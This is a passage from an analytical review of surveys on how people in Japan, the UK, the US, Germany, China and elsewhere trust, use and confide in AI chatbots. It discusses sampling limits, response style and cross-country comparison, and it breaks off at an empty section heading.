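Fukuzawa (2026), in *Talking Over Worries: AI Rather Than Humans?*, argues that people are choosing AI because a human listener might reject or criticize them. The article, from the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, also reports that about half of unmarried men in Japan have nobody to talk to about their worries. This suggests a simpler explanation for some of Shibuya's results, because "matters that I cannot tell others" could mean either shameful secrets or worries that a person has no one to tell.

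Japanese surveys disagree about how AI compares with people as a listener, largely because they asked different questions. The advertising company Dentsu (2025) found that 64.9% of people who used chatbots at least weekly could share their feelings with one, about the same as for a best friend (64.6%) or their mother (62.7%). When the Consumer Commission asked chatbot users to rank whom they found easiest to consult, including chatbots, only 11% put a chatbot first, behind a spouse or partner (36%) and a friend or their mother (16% each). Someone who can share their feelings with a chatbot may still prefer to talk to a spouse.

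In a later Dentsu survey, from May 2026, 33.9% of 3,000 people in Japan said they often consulted AI, and 43.6% of those preferred talking to AI over talking to people. Onoe's *Do People Prefer Talking to AI Over Other People!?* reports that the people with this preference were more eager than average to meet others and share experiences with friends. They were also far more likely to feel at peace in the digital world than in the real one. Onoe suggests that sociable people get tired of having to "read the room" and that AI gives them a rest. This fits the idea that reserve makes AI attractive, but Dentsu didn't ask about fear of judgment, and people in other countries get tired of company too.

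Shibuya's survey can't show whether Japan differs from other countries, because everyone in the sample lives in Japan. Among American users, perceived non-humanity might be more common, less common or equally common, and its link with confiding might be stronger or weaker. Figures from other surveys don't provide the missing comparison. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* puts the share of American adult internet users who have significant emotional or social interactions with AI at 27%. Shibuya's figure is 12%, but it covers only people who used generative AI and had consulted it on something they couldn't tell others, so the difference between the figures is almost no evidence of which country is more open.

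To test the theory properly, researchers would ask people in both countries how willing they are to tell the same secret to a friend and to a chatbot, and how much they fear each one's judgment. If the theory is right, the gap between friend and chatbot should be smaller in Japan, and fear of judgment should explain the difference between the countries. A smaller gap alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because Japanese reserve toward friends would shrink it anyway. In the closest existing comparison, Seaborn and colleagues' study of imagined conversations with voice assistants, the Japanese conversations were less personal than the American ones, which the theory wouldn't predict.

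### Non-humanity and anthropomorphism

Shibuya was explaining why some people in one country confide in AI and others don't, while Folk and colleagues were explaining why average expected enjoyment of chatbots differs between countries. This difference may account for their seemingly conflicting results. Shibuya found that people are drawn to AI because it isn't human, and Folk and colleagues found that people in China and Japan expect to enjoy chatbots more partly because they see more humanlike qualities in technology.

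Differences between individuals and differences between countries can have separate causes. If fear of judgment varies widely from person to person but is equally common in Japan and the United States, it would help explain who confides in each country but not the gap between them. Anthropomorphism could produce the opposite pattern if its average differs between the countries but it has little to do with whether a person shares secrets. People can also enjoy someone's company without confiding in them, and many have a friend who is great fun at dinner but whom they would never trust with a secret.

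The two beliefs can also coexist in one person. The iCub study suggested that people in Japan and Korea can see a mind in a machine without seeing it as more human. A user in Japan could similarly find a chatbot attentive and still feel that it is outside the world of colleagues and relatives whose opinions matter. Shibuya's measure of similar reasoning points in this direction, since anyone who agrees that an AI's "thought process" resembles their own has credited it with something like thought. Shibuya's analysis had no separate measure of anthropomorphism, so its results can't be used to tell which belief matters more.

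The accounts do not necessarily conflict, because making a chatbot more humanlike does not always have the same effect on how much people confide. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a paper on conversational interfaces, describes mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to an embodied agent or a human interviewer. In others, people told a chatbot more when it disclosed something about itself. The effect may depend on which human quality the chatbot has, since a face can make people feel watched while hearing a disclosure in return can make them feel less exposed.

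Users also describe the appeal of AI in ways that don't fit neatly under either heading. One person interviewed by the Media Environment Research Institute, which belongs to the same advertising group that supplied Shibuya's data, was happy that AI affirmed even feelings the user considered bad. Affirming those feelings goes further than not judging them.

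## Adults' trust in AI and use of it in Japan and four other countries

Everyone in Shibuya's sample lived in Japan and already used generative AI. In two other surveys, researchers asked people in Japan and other countries the same questions, and included people who didn't use AI. The results seem to conflict. People in Japan trusted AI considerably more than people in Britain, but they used it less than people in the United States, Germany and China, and fewer of them saw it as a friend.

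### Trust in AI in Japan and Britain

For *Beyond the machine*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026) surveyed 2,195 adults in Japan and 1,040 in the UK in November 2024. They recruited participants through Rakuten Insight's online panel in Japan and YouGov's in the UK. Participants rated their trust in AI from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The average was 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in the UK, a medium to large difference (d of about 0.73).

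If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from Japan would trust AI more than a randomly chosen Briton about 70% of the time. About half of the Japanese respondents and nearly four in five of the British ones would have chosen 3 or lower. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, which suggests that people in both countries tended to distrust AI, but those in Japan distrusted it less.

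| Average rating (1 to 7) | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.41 | 2.48 |
| Optimism about AI (eight questions) | 4.30 | 3.65 |
| "AI scares me" | 4.48 | 4.88 |
| "AI will replace my job role entirely" | 3.63 | 3.24 |
| Trust in the national government | 3.36 | 2.85 |
| Trust in university scientists | 4.19 | 4.76 |
| Trust in people in general | 3.12 | 3.52 |

Response style may account for part of the gap. In every row except the last, the Japanese average is closer to the midpoint, as it was for most of the cleaning robot ratings in Zeng and colleagues' study. The two averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint only for optimism, and a habit of choosing middle answers couldn't cause that difference by itself. People in Japan were probably more favorable to AI, though perhaps by less than the trust ratings suggest.

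More of the Japanese respondents had a degree (52%, compared with 37% of the British respondents), but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Graduates in both countries trusted AI slightly less than other people with similar attitudes, so the larger share of graduates should have lowered the Japanese average.

### Institutions or tradition?

Most people can't judge how reliable an AI system is, so they may rely on their opinion of the scientists who develop it and the government that regulates it. Researchers call this trust transfer. Pickering and colleagues were testing this explanation, which doesn't involve animism or humanlike machines.

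To test this, Pickering and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much trust in AI differs between people who are one point apart on, say, trust in government but alike on the other things the survey measured.

| Difference in trust in AI for each extra point of | Japan | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in university scientists | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Trust in the national government | 0.14 | 0.10 |
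| Trust in people in general | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Optimism about AI | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Fear of AI | −0.10 | −0.16 |
| Expecting AI to take one's job | 0.07 | 0.03 |

In both countries, all three kinds of trust were associated with higher trust in AI. Trust in scientists mattered most in Japan, while hopes and fears about the technology mattered more in the UK. The last row comes from a separate analysis of people who answered the question about jobs, and its British figure could be due to chance.

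Pickering and colleagues had expected people who feared for their jobs to trust AI less, but in Japan they trusted it slightly more. The researchers suggest that in an ageing society with a shortage of workers, people may see automation as a practical necessity. Another possibility is that people who believe AI could do their whole job must think it works well, although this should also apply in the UK. The Japanese and British samples may also not be equivalent. Only people in work were supposed to answer, yet 90% of the Japanese sample and 75% of the British sample did, even though the average age was the same.

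These results explain differences between people within each country better than the difference between Japan and the UK. Japanese respondents trusted their government more than British respondents trusted theirs (by 0.51 points), but they trusted scientists less (by 0.57) and other people less (by 0.40). Multiplying these gaps by the Japanese figures in the second table gives 0.07 − 0.14 − 0.04, so trust in AI should be about 0.1 points lower in Japan than in the UK. The British figures give a similar result (0.04 lower). Trust in AI was actually 0.93 points higher in Japan.

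Adding optimism and fear to the calculation raises the prediction for Japan, but all these attitudes together still account for less than a third of the gap. Optimism about AI is also so similar to trust in AI that it hardly counts as an explanation. The rest of the gap could come from response style, the survey panels, news coverage or culture.

Pickering and colleagues didn't ask about religion, animism or how humanlike AI seems, so their data can't show that trust in AI depends on institutions rather than tradition. But trust in AI rises with trust in university scientists in Japan, and more steeply than in the UK. There would be no obvious reason for this if Japanese trust in AI came mainly from a sense that objects have an inner life. Part of the link may be artificial, because the questions about AI and scientists used similar scales and some people favor one end of any scale. The survey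 also can't show whether trust in institutions leads to trust in AI.

Global polls also find less worry about AI in Japan than in the UK. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which interviewed nationally representative samples by telephone in Japan, the UK and Germany. In Japan, 28% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 29% in Germany, 39% in the UK and 50% in the US. Few were mainly excited in any of these countries (16% in Japan, 17% in Germany, 13% in the UK and 10% in the US). Differences in concern between countries don't match differences in confidence in institutions either, since only 41% of people in Japan trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 57% in the UK and 70% in Germany. Within both Japan and the UK,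 though, people who were mainly excited were 20 percentage points more likely to trust their country's regulation than people who were mainly concerned, as trust transfer theory predicts. Attitudes also vary within Asia and the Pacific. According to the polling company Ipsos (2026), 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea were excited about AI, compared with 36% in Australia, and Japan fitted neither pattern.

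### Use of generative AI in four countries

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications compared generative AI use in Japan, the US, Germany and China. Its most recent online survey, from January and February 2026, covered 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries, all aged 15 to 69 and members of online panels. The ministry calls this the 2025 survey because it labels its surveys by fiscal year.

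| Had used generative AI | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, aged 20 and over | 9.1% | 46.3% | 34.6% | 56.3% |
| 2024 survey, aged 20 and over | 26.7% | 68.8% | 59.2% | 81.2% |
| 2025 survey, aged 20 and over | 52.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% | 93.1% |
| 2025 survey, aged 15 and over | 58.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 93.6% |

The share of people in Japan who had used generative AI rose from 26.7% to 58.8%, but this overstates the change because the ministry added 15- to 19-year-olds to the latest survey, and nearly all of them had used it. Without them the figure is 52.2%, still almost double the previous year's. Among people aged 20 and over, use rose by about 25 points in Japan, 12 in Germany and China, and 6 in the US. The third row for the other countries is an average of the ministry's figures for each age group.

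Neither figure for Japan is a good estimate for the whole population. According to the ministry's overview, the survey company recruited equal numbers from each age group, so people aged 15 to 19 make up a sixth of the sample, though that group spans only five years. The survey left out people aged 70 and over, who probably use AI least. Other surveys have found much higher or lower use in Japan. The comparison between countries is more reliable because the age quotas were the same everywhere, but the ministry warns that the panels may not match each country's population in other ways, such as the share of people living in rural areas. This could matter most in China, where an online panel may leave out many poorer and rural people.

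Japan's shortfall in generative AI use was largest among people in their thirties and forties. In Japan, 56% of people in their thirties had used it, compared with 88% in the US, 89% in Germany and 96% in China. Among people in their fifties, the gap was 18 points with the US and 10 with Germany. People in Japan who had used generative AI also used it less often. About 30% used it almost every day, compared with 48% of users in the US, 46% in Germany and 43% in China.

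### Why more trust doesn't mean more use

The two surveys can both be right, because one compares Japan with the UK and the other compares it with three different countries. But people in the UK probably use chatbots more than people in Japan do. Enock and Margetts found that 92.7% of UK adults had tried one by December 2025, and differences in method probably don't explain the whole gap with Japan. So people in Japan probably trust AI more than people in the UK do but use it less, which means something other than trust must affect use.

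The ministry asked people who had never used text-generating AI, such as ChatGPT, why they hadn't. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason for not using text-generating AI | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No need for it in daily life or work | 42.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% | 24.7% |
| Don't know how to use it | 38.8% | 18.5% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| Worried about leaks, security or safety | 10.4% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
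| Worried about quality | 6.5% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 26.0% |

The Chinese figures represent only about 73 people, because so few respondents in China had never used AI. Non-users in Japan were about half as likely as those in the US to mention worries about security or quality, and about twice as likely to say they didn't know how to use AI. Distrust therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in Japan. It could still play a part, since people who distrust a technology may never try to learn it, and may find it easier to say they don't know how to use it than to say they distrust it.

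Work may be one reason why fewer people in Japan have learned to use generative AI. In a separate survey, also described in the overview, the ministry asked managers whether their companies had an organized effort to change how they work with generative AI. In Japan, 27% had none, compared with between 1% and 5% in the other countries. Among companies that had one, including those that only helped individual employees work faster, 40% in Japan offered ways to learn the necessary skills, compared with 60% or more elsewhere. This would fit the wide gap among people in their thirties and forties, who are the most likely to learn a new tool at work. But the ministry surveyed managers and the general public separately, so it can't link a person's use of AI to their employer's policy.

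The timing of the trust survey matters too. In November 2024, most people in Japan had never used generative AI, so many of Pickering and colleagues' respondents there were rating something they knew only from the news. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, Japan had the highest share of adults who said they had heard or read a lot about AI, at 53%. Someone who has read about medical breakthroughs may trust AI more than someone who has seen it invent a reference. Use can also spread without experience raising trust. Pickering and colleagues cite Kreps and colleagues (2023), who found in the US that people may be willing to use AI without trusting it to the same degree.

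In Pew's poll, Japan and Germany had almost identical shares of people who were concerned and excited about AI. But in the ministry's survey, the share of people aged 20 and over who had used generative AI was about 19 percentage points higher in Germany than in Japan. General feelings about AI therefore don't determine how many people use it.

Japan looks much more distrustful of AI in research comparing it with other Asian countries. In *Generative AI Users Double in a Year* (2026), the science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai reports a survey by Hakuhodo's research institute of city residents in Japan, China, India and Southeast Asia. In Japan, 59.3% said they didn't believe AI, the highest share in the nine countries. China was second, with 35.4%. This is compatible with Pickering and colleagues' results if trust is higher in Japan than in the UK but lower than in most of Asia. Pickering and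 colleagues' ratings also imply that about half of people in Japan were on the distrustful side of the scale, which is not far from 59%.

Koiwai also reports that more than half of respondents to the Consumer Commission's survey trusted generative AI, but the survey included only people who used it. A newspaper could therefore describe the Japanese public as either trusting or distrustful, depending on whether it compared Japan with Britain or China, or whether it cited figures for AI users or the whole population.

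### Advice, friendship and emotional support

Few figures on confiding in AI can be compared across countries, but the ministry's survey includes some. The ministry asked people what they relied on for expert advice about their physical or mental health, their life or their future. In Japan, 19.9% used only or mainly AI, compared with 49.5% in China and between 27% and 34% in the US and Germany.

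The ministry concludes that people in Japan rely more on means other than AI, but the difference is less clear for this kind of advice. About 52% in Japan relied only or mainly on other means, which is within the range for the US and Germany (43% to 54%). The countries differ more in the share of people who said they had never been in this situation, which was 28% in Japan, 19% to 22% in the US and Germany, and 8% in China. Among the other respondents, the share using only or mainly AI is about 28% in Japan, 33% to 44% in the US and Germany, and 54% in China. People in Japan still turn to AI least, but part of the gap arises because they seek such advice less often.

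If reserve makes AI especially attractive in Japan, Japanese users should be the most likely to say they use generative AI to ask about things that are hard to raise with other people. In the ministry's survey, 29.0% of people in Japan who had used generative AI chose this reason, compared with 37.3% in China, 36.9% in the US and 24.6% in Germany, the lowest share. The test is weak, because Japanese users chose fewer reasons overall (about 2.6 each, compared with 2.9 in the US and 3.5 in China) and the question doesn't mention judgment.

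The ministry also asked what generative AI was to people, and they could choose several answers.

| Generative AI is | Japan | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine or tool | 38.3% | 46.0% | 43.3% | 21.2% |
| A dictionary or encyclopedia | 28.9% | 24.5% | 28.8% | 26.9% |
| A secretary or assistant | 21.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 44.7% |
| A counselor | 12.9% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
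| A friend | 10.9% | 25.3% | 14.1% | 39.9% |
| A family member | 6.2% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 22.1% |
| A romantic partner | 2.8% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 6.6% |

Japan had the lowest shares of adults who called AI a friend, family member or romantic partner, despite its reputation for bonding with machines. Americans were more than twice as likely as people in Japan to call AI a friend. The Chinese figures fit studies by Folk and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, in which people in China wanted a more social relationship with AI than Americans did.

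Some of the differences probably come from the questionnaire. People in Japan chose about 1.5 descriptions each, compared with 2.0 in the US, 2.1 in Germany and 2.6 in China, so Japan's figures were low for almost every description. Translation may explain why the figure for "counselor" is so much higher in Germany than in the US. The common German word "Berater" covers advisers of any kind, including financial ones.

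The percentages also include people who had never used generative AI, who made up 41% of the Japanese sample. If none of them called it a friend, about 19% of users in both Japan and Germany did, compared with 33% in the US and 43% in China. On that assumption, Japan's figure is lower than Germany's because fewer people in Japan use AI.

People also reported how often they felt certain things about generative AI, including that they could share their feelings with it without reluctance and that it supported them emotionally.

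| | Japan | US and Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can share feelings: often | 16% | 21–24% | 23% |
| Can share feelings: often or sometimes | 50% | 46–52% | 67% |
| Feel emotionally supported: often | 8% | 15–17% | 18% |
| Feel emotionally supported: often or sometimes | 31% | 41–45% | 63% |

The ministry reports that these feelings were less common in Japan than in the other three countries. This is true if only people who often had them are counted. If people who sometimes had them are included, Japan falls between the US and Germany on sharing feelings, the survey's closest measure of confiding. A preference for mild answers could explain the difference. Japan is lower than the other three countries on emotional support by either measure. People in Japan may be about as willing as Americans and Germans to tell AI how they feel, but less likely to feel that it helps. The respondents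 included people who don't use AI, who could only guess.

The ministry suggests that people feel closer to generative AI the more they use it, and that Japan may come to resemble the other countries as use spreads. But use can't fully explain the differences between countries. In the ministry's own figures, 75.6% of people in both the US and Germany had used generative AI, but Americans were nearly twice as likely to call it a friend. People could also be using AI more because they enjoy its company.

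## AI companions among young people in different countries

Japan's communications ministry suggests that people feel closer to AI the more they use it. If so, young people should be the first to show it. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a study of friendship among young people in 16 countries, including Japan. They asked about friends met in person, friends known only online, and AI.

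### Sixteen countries

According to SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site, 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 took part in the survey between 28 May and 21 August 2026, or about 1,000 per country if the samples were of similar size. Across the countries, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion.

The last figure is easy to misread because Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports at one point that a third of young people had an AI companion, and at another that a third had used AI as one. Someone who chatted with ChatGPT on one lonely evening might fit only the second description. Most of these people weren't replacing friends. About 93% of all respondents had a close friend they saw in person, so even if everyone else had used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion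 users would still have had such a friend. *Vek*, a Russian newspaper, reports that only 4% of respondents had close digital relationships but no friend they met in person.

Almost half of Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, a medium rating was the most common. With samples of this size, chance can't explain the gap between Australia and Poland, but it doesn't show that Australians are fonder of AI companions in general, because only people who had used AI as a companion gave a rating. For example, if 20% of young people in one country had done so and half of them rated it highly, that would be 10% of all young people there, about the same as in a country where 60% had done so and 15% of them rated it highly (9%). Translation may also matter, because the usual Polish word for "friend" implies a closer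 bond than the English one does.

The Australian figure is also higher than the 41% of people across all the countries who, according to *Vek*, rated their in-person friendships as highly supportive and close. This doesn't show that AI companions in Australia are as good as human friends. Gallup's researchers warn that young people may expect different things from an AI companion and a friend, and a relationship that requires little may be easy to rate highly.

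The published country figures on companionship cover Australia and Poland. The figure reported for Japan covers daily use of AI for any purpose, including homework.

Gallup's page about the study is titled *Boston Children's Hospital - Pinterest Report Launch*, so the image-sharing company Pinterest evidently had a part in it, probably as a funder. Pinterest was also the first company to sign the lab's pledge on making the internet healthier, according to Pinterest's newsroom. In its press release *The wellbeing edit* (2026), the company says the best thing people can find online is "a reason to go offline" and contrasts itself with social media that trap users. Two of the study's findings suit that message. In-person friendships had the strongest link with well-being, and people who often watched short videos rated their lives lower. This isn't a reason to think the findings are wrong, and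 Gallup also reported a result less convenient for Pinterest, that young people found scrolling almost as helpful against loneliness as seeing friends.

### Why the link with loneliness doesn't show cause

People who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than those who didn't. Gallup's researchers wrote that they could not tell whether lonely young people turn to AI, whether AI companions affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Living mostly online could explain both, since people with online-only friends were also more likely to use AI for companionship. So could lacking a trusted adult outside the family, which the researchers found was strongly associated with having no close friendships of any kind. A teenager without such an adult might well feel lonely and also ask a chatbot for advice.

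Combining data from different countries can also create a misleading link between AI companion use and loneliness. In this invented example, two countries each have 1,000 respondents, and AI companion use is unrelated to loneliness within either country.

| | Used AI as a companion | Lonely among those who did | Lonely among those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 200 | 10% | 10% |
| Country B | 400 | 30% | 30% |
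| Both together | 600 | 23% | 19% |

Companion users seem lonelier in the combined sample only because more of them live in the lonelier country. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing people within each country. Gallup's team adjusted for country when they studied short videos, and the AI figures need the same adjustment.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two groups should have been equally lonely at the start, so a later difference could be attributed to how long they went without AI. After two weeks, those who had given it up for the full period were slightly less lonely than the others (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). They had also met more people in person and spent more time socializing. Some said they had asked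 other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

The experiment is evidence that using AI can add to loneliness, but it didn't test AI companions, since 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. Someone who uses AI every day for schoolwork might become a little lonelier without ever treating it as a friend. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after participants went back to AI (β = −0.16), possibly because they kept some new habits. Participants also knew they were giving up AI, which may have led some to make a point of seeing friends. In earlier experiments, chatbots used for company reduced loneliness for a short time or had little lasting effect. The effect of AI on loneliness probably depends on what people would otherwise be doing.

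### Daily use and national culture

Gallup's figures on daily use put Japan well ahead of the English-speaking countries.

| | Young people who use AI at least once a day |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Almost 40% |
| Japan and Italy | About 35% |
| United States, Canada and UK | About 20% |

Nearly half of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. Among adults, Japan ranks below the United States rather than above it, with fewer people in Japan having used generative AI than in the United States, Germany or China.

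Explanations based on national culture don't fit this pattern well. If Shinto, robot comics or a custom of reserve made people in Japan more or less open to AI than Americans, the effect should go in the same direction at every age. The popular culture explanation is especially hard to support because people now in their forties also grew up with Doraemon, and theirs is one of the age groups in which Japan trails the other countries most. The shortage of AI training at work in Japan is a better explanation for the gap among adults, since teenagers don't need an employer's permission to use ChatGPT.

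It is reasonable to argue that culture affects how people relate to AI rather than how often they use it. A belief that objects have an inner life has no obvious bearing on whether a student uses a chatbot to check an essay, but it could affect whether the student thinks of the chatbot as a friend. A cultural explanation could also allow for change between generations, but this gives up much of the original claim, because a trait that differs between parents and their children is no longer a trait of the nation. Japan ranks next to Italy, ahead of the United States and Britain but behind Brazil, which also doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West.

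The figures for young people and adults come from two different surveys, which may have reached different kinds of people. The ministry's figures imply that about 36% of its American respondents aged 15 to 69 used generative AI almost every day. Gallup's figure for young Americans was much lower, at 20%, and young people are unlikely to use AI less than their parents do. The Americans in the ministry's online panel were therefore probably unusually keen on AI, and the true gap between American and Japanese adults may be smaller than it appears.

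School holidays could have affected the Gallup figures. Most American students are on holiday from June, but Japanese schools stay open until late July, so some young Americans may have answered when they had no homework. Holidays can't be the whole explanation, because Italian schools also close in June and Italy's daily use was as high as Japan's.

The ministry's survey provides a check that avoids both problems because it asked the same questions in Japan and the United States in January and February. Each age group was the same size, so the averages in the ministry's 2026 white paper imply that about 92% of people aged 15 to 19 in Japan had used generative AI, compared with about 82% of Americans of that age. The American figure is based on only about 100 teenagers, and having ever used AI is different from using it daily, but here too, use was higher among young people in Japan.

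### Teenagers in the United States, Brazil and France

Frequent AI use might lead to companionship, or it might just mean more homework help. A second survey by the Digital Wellness Lab distinguishes between these uses but doesn't include Japan. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026), Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in November and December 2025. The survey was online, in English, Portuguese or French.

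| | US | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a chatbot daily | 36% | 46% | 20% |
| Often use one to search for answers | 67% | 82% | 70% |
| Often use one to socialize | 30% | 34% | 13% |
| Often use one to express thoughts and feelings | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| Consider chatbots moderately or very important in daily life | 38% | 70% | 30% |

French teenagers searched for answers with a chatbot about as often as Americans did, but were less than half as likely to use one often for company or to express their feelings. Brazilians were ahead of Americans on every measure, by ten points on daily use and 32 on how important they consider chatbots, but by only three or four points on the two social uses. A country's overall enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor predictor of how many of its teenagers confide in it.

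The survey also bears on Shibuya's idea that people confide in AI because it won't judge them. Three-quarters of teenagers in both the United States and France described a chatbot they often used as nonjudgmental, but the French teenagers expressed their feelings to chatbots less often, so this belief can't explain the difference between the two countries. The French teenagers' shorter experience with chatbots may be one reason, since only 22% of them had used chatbots for at least a year, compared with 47% of the Americans. The belief could still help explain who confides within each country.

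Only teenagers who had already used a chatbot could take part, so the figures overstate use among all teenagers, probably most in countries where fewer have tried one. This requirement could also explain part of the gap between the 36% daily use among these Americans and Gallup's 20%, but it can't easily explain all of it, because that would mean only 56% of young Americans use chatbots. The younger age range, the time of year and the wording may account for the rest. Brazil was ahead of the United States in both surveys, so that difference is one of the more secure findings about young people.

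The survey had a sponsor. The lab also benefits when the subject appears to need more attention, because its work is to study how technology affects children and advise on healthy use. Bickham and colleagues recommend further study of chatbots' role in teenagers' emotional lives, but they also write that most teenagers aren't mainly looking for companionship from chatbots. They report that more than half in all three countries had sought advice from parents or friends on the same topics they raised with AI.

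### Who finds a chatbot easier to confide in

In September 2026, Young Life, a Christian organization that runs clubs and camps for teenagers, published a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), more than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

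This finding is modest because of the word "some." Almost everyone has a relative they would never tell a secret, so a person could agree with the statement and still tell their best friend everything. "Most" could mean anything over half, so the result shows only that at least about one in six of all respondents felt this way. People who hadn't tried an AI companion presumably didn't answer the question, and they may include many who would find it hard to confide in one.

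Young Life has adults befriend teenagers, so evidence that young people lack close relationships supports its case for that work. The coverage has a similar emphasis. Christian Today's *Third of young people now turning to AI for friendship, research finds* describes teenagers as increasingly turning to AI companions, but a survey can't show an increase without an earlier one to compare it with.

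Young Life's share is close to Gallup's 33%, but this may be a coincidence. Other surveys of young people have found much higher figures, mainly because their questions were about something else.

| Survey | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Ages 15 to 22, 16 countries | 33% had used AI as a companion |
| Young Life | Adolescents and young adults, 11 countries | More than a third had an AI companion |
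| Autonomy Institute | Ages 18 to 24, UK | Four in five had interacted with an AI companion |
| Common Sense Media | Teenagers, US | More than seven in ten had used an AI companion |

The last two figures come from the countries where Gallup found some of the lowest daily use. Muldoon and Mullally's Autonomy Institute report counted any interaction with an AI companion, and only about half of those who had tried one were regular users. The Star's *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (2025) says that everyone counted in the American figure had confided in AI. Yet about half of those teenagers saw the bots as tools, and only a third used them for friendship, emotional support, romance, role-play or conversation practice. Comparing a British figure from one of these surveys with a Japanese figure from another could therefore be misleading.

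How easy people find it to confide in a chatbot also depends on whom it is compared with. In an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people in Europe, which Reuters reported in *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (2026), 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 49% for a healthcare professional and 37% for a psychologist. More found it easy with people close to them. Young Life's result is compatible with this, since young people could find a chatbot easier to talk to than an aunt or a psychologist but harder than a close friend.

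### Girls in Japan who ask AI about their worries

The most detailed figures on young people in Japan confiding in AI come from a survey by the Consumer Commission, part of the Cabinet Office. The commission contacted 30,001 people aged 10 and over in February 2026 to find generative AI users, then surveyed 1,442 of those users, with 103 males and 103 females in each age group.

Bernama's *Half Of Teenage Girls In Japan Use AI For Advice* (2026), a report from the Japanese news agency Kyodo, puts the share of teenage girls who consulted AI about their worries at 52.4%, the highest of any age and sex group. More than 30% of women in their twenties, thirties and forties did so, compared with fewer than 30% of men in every age group. The average for the whole sample was 23.3%.

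The headline omits the fact that every girl in the survey already used generative AI, though the article includes it. If four in five girls that age use it, about 42% of all girls that age consult it about their worries. The Japanese age group also covers ages 10 to 19, so it includes children too young to be called teenagers in English. The 52.4% figure represents 54 of 103 girls, a sample so small that the true share among girls who use AI could be anywhere from about 43% to 62%, even if the sample was otherwise perfect.

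The Consumer Commission is a consumer protection body, so it has reason to look for harm. A June 2026 discussion paper from its secretariat lists psychological dependence, similar to dependence on a person, among the problems for its expert panel to consider. But most respondents to the survey reported no negative effects. More than 90% typically used AI for less than an hour at a time, just over 20% used it every day, and around 10% thought it helped them feel less lonely.

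*Japan confronts the dark side of its teenagers' AI addiction* (Ryall, 2026) nevertheless treats the habit as a Japanese problem. It describes experts' concern that Japanese adolescents turn to AI by instinct instead of using their own judgment. Its main example is a girl who allegedly took part in beating a boy and then asked AI how much money to demand from him. One extreme case can't show how common the behavior is in Japan, or whether it is more common there than elsewhere. In the three-country survey, more than 30% of teenagers in both the United States and Brazil often asked AI for advice on subjects such as health or going to college.

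Japan may be more distinctive in how boys and girls differ. In the United States, Bickham and colleagues found that boys were more likely than girls to use chatbots daily (42% against 30%), to see one as a potential friend (46% against 33%), and to use AI to express their emotions. In Japan, girls and women took their worries to AI more often than boys and men did. The questions differed, though, and a girl who asks for advice about a quarrel may not think of the chatbot as a friend. If the contrast is real, the measured difference between the two countries would depend on the share of boys and girls in each study, and national averages would hide the contrast.

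In the Japanese survey, 63.1% of teenage girls trusted AI's advice on personal relationships at least somewhat, compared with 38.6% of the whole sample. Enock and Margetts found that 38% of British adults trusted chatbots at least somewhat on the same subject. The two countries' averages are almost identical on this subject, the one closest to confiding, although Pickering and colleagues found much higher general trust in AI in Japan than in the UK. The samples aren't equivalent, because the Japanese one included only AI users and gave children and people over 70 the same weight as everyone else.

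## Why findings from one country may not hold in another

Most research on how people treat computers and robots has used Western participants. Psychologists call such samples WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a label that Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced in 2010. In *How WEIRD is CHI?* (2021), Linxen and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and reported that 73% of the findings came from Western samples, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. In 2023, Katie Seaborn, Giulia Barbareschi and Shruti Chandra came to a similar conclusion about research on human–robot interaction.

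Seaborn and colleagues point out that developers train voice assistants mostly on English or Western material, and that Japan relies heavily on imports such as Alexa and Siri. They also cite a study by Huang and Zhang in which British customers wanted a voice assistant to use plain language during a transaction and richer language at other times, while Taiwanese customers wanted the opposite.

Studying Japan doesn't by itself solve the problem of narrow samples. Japan is also educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, so it differs from the usual samples only in not being Western. Shibuya's survey of AI users adds a less-studied country, but its results may not hold elsewhere, just as results from the United States may not.

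### What may fail to carry over

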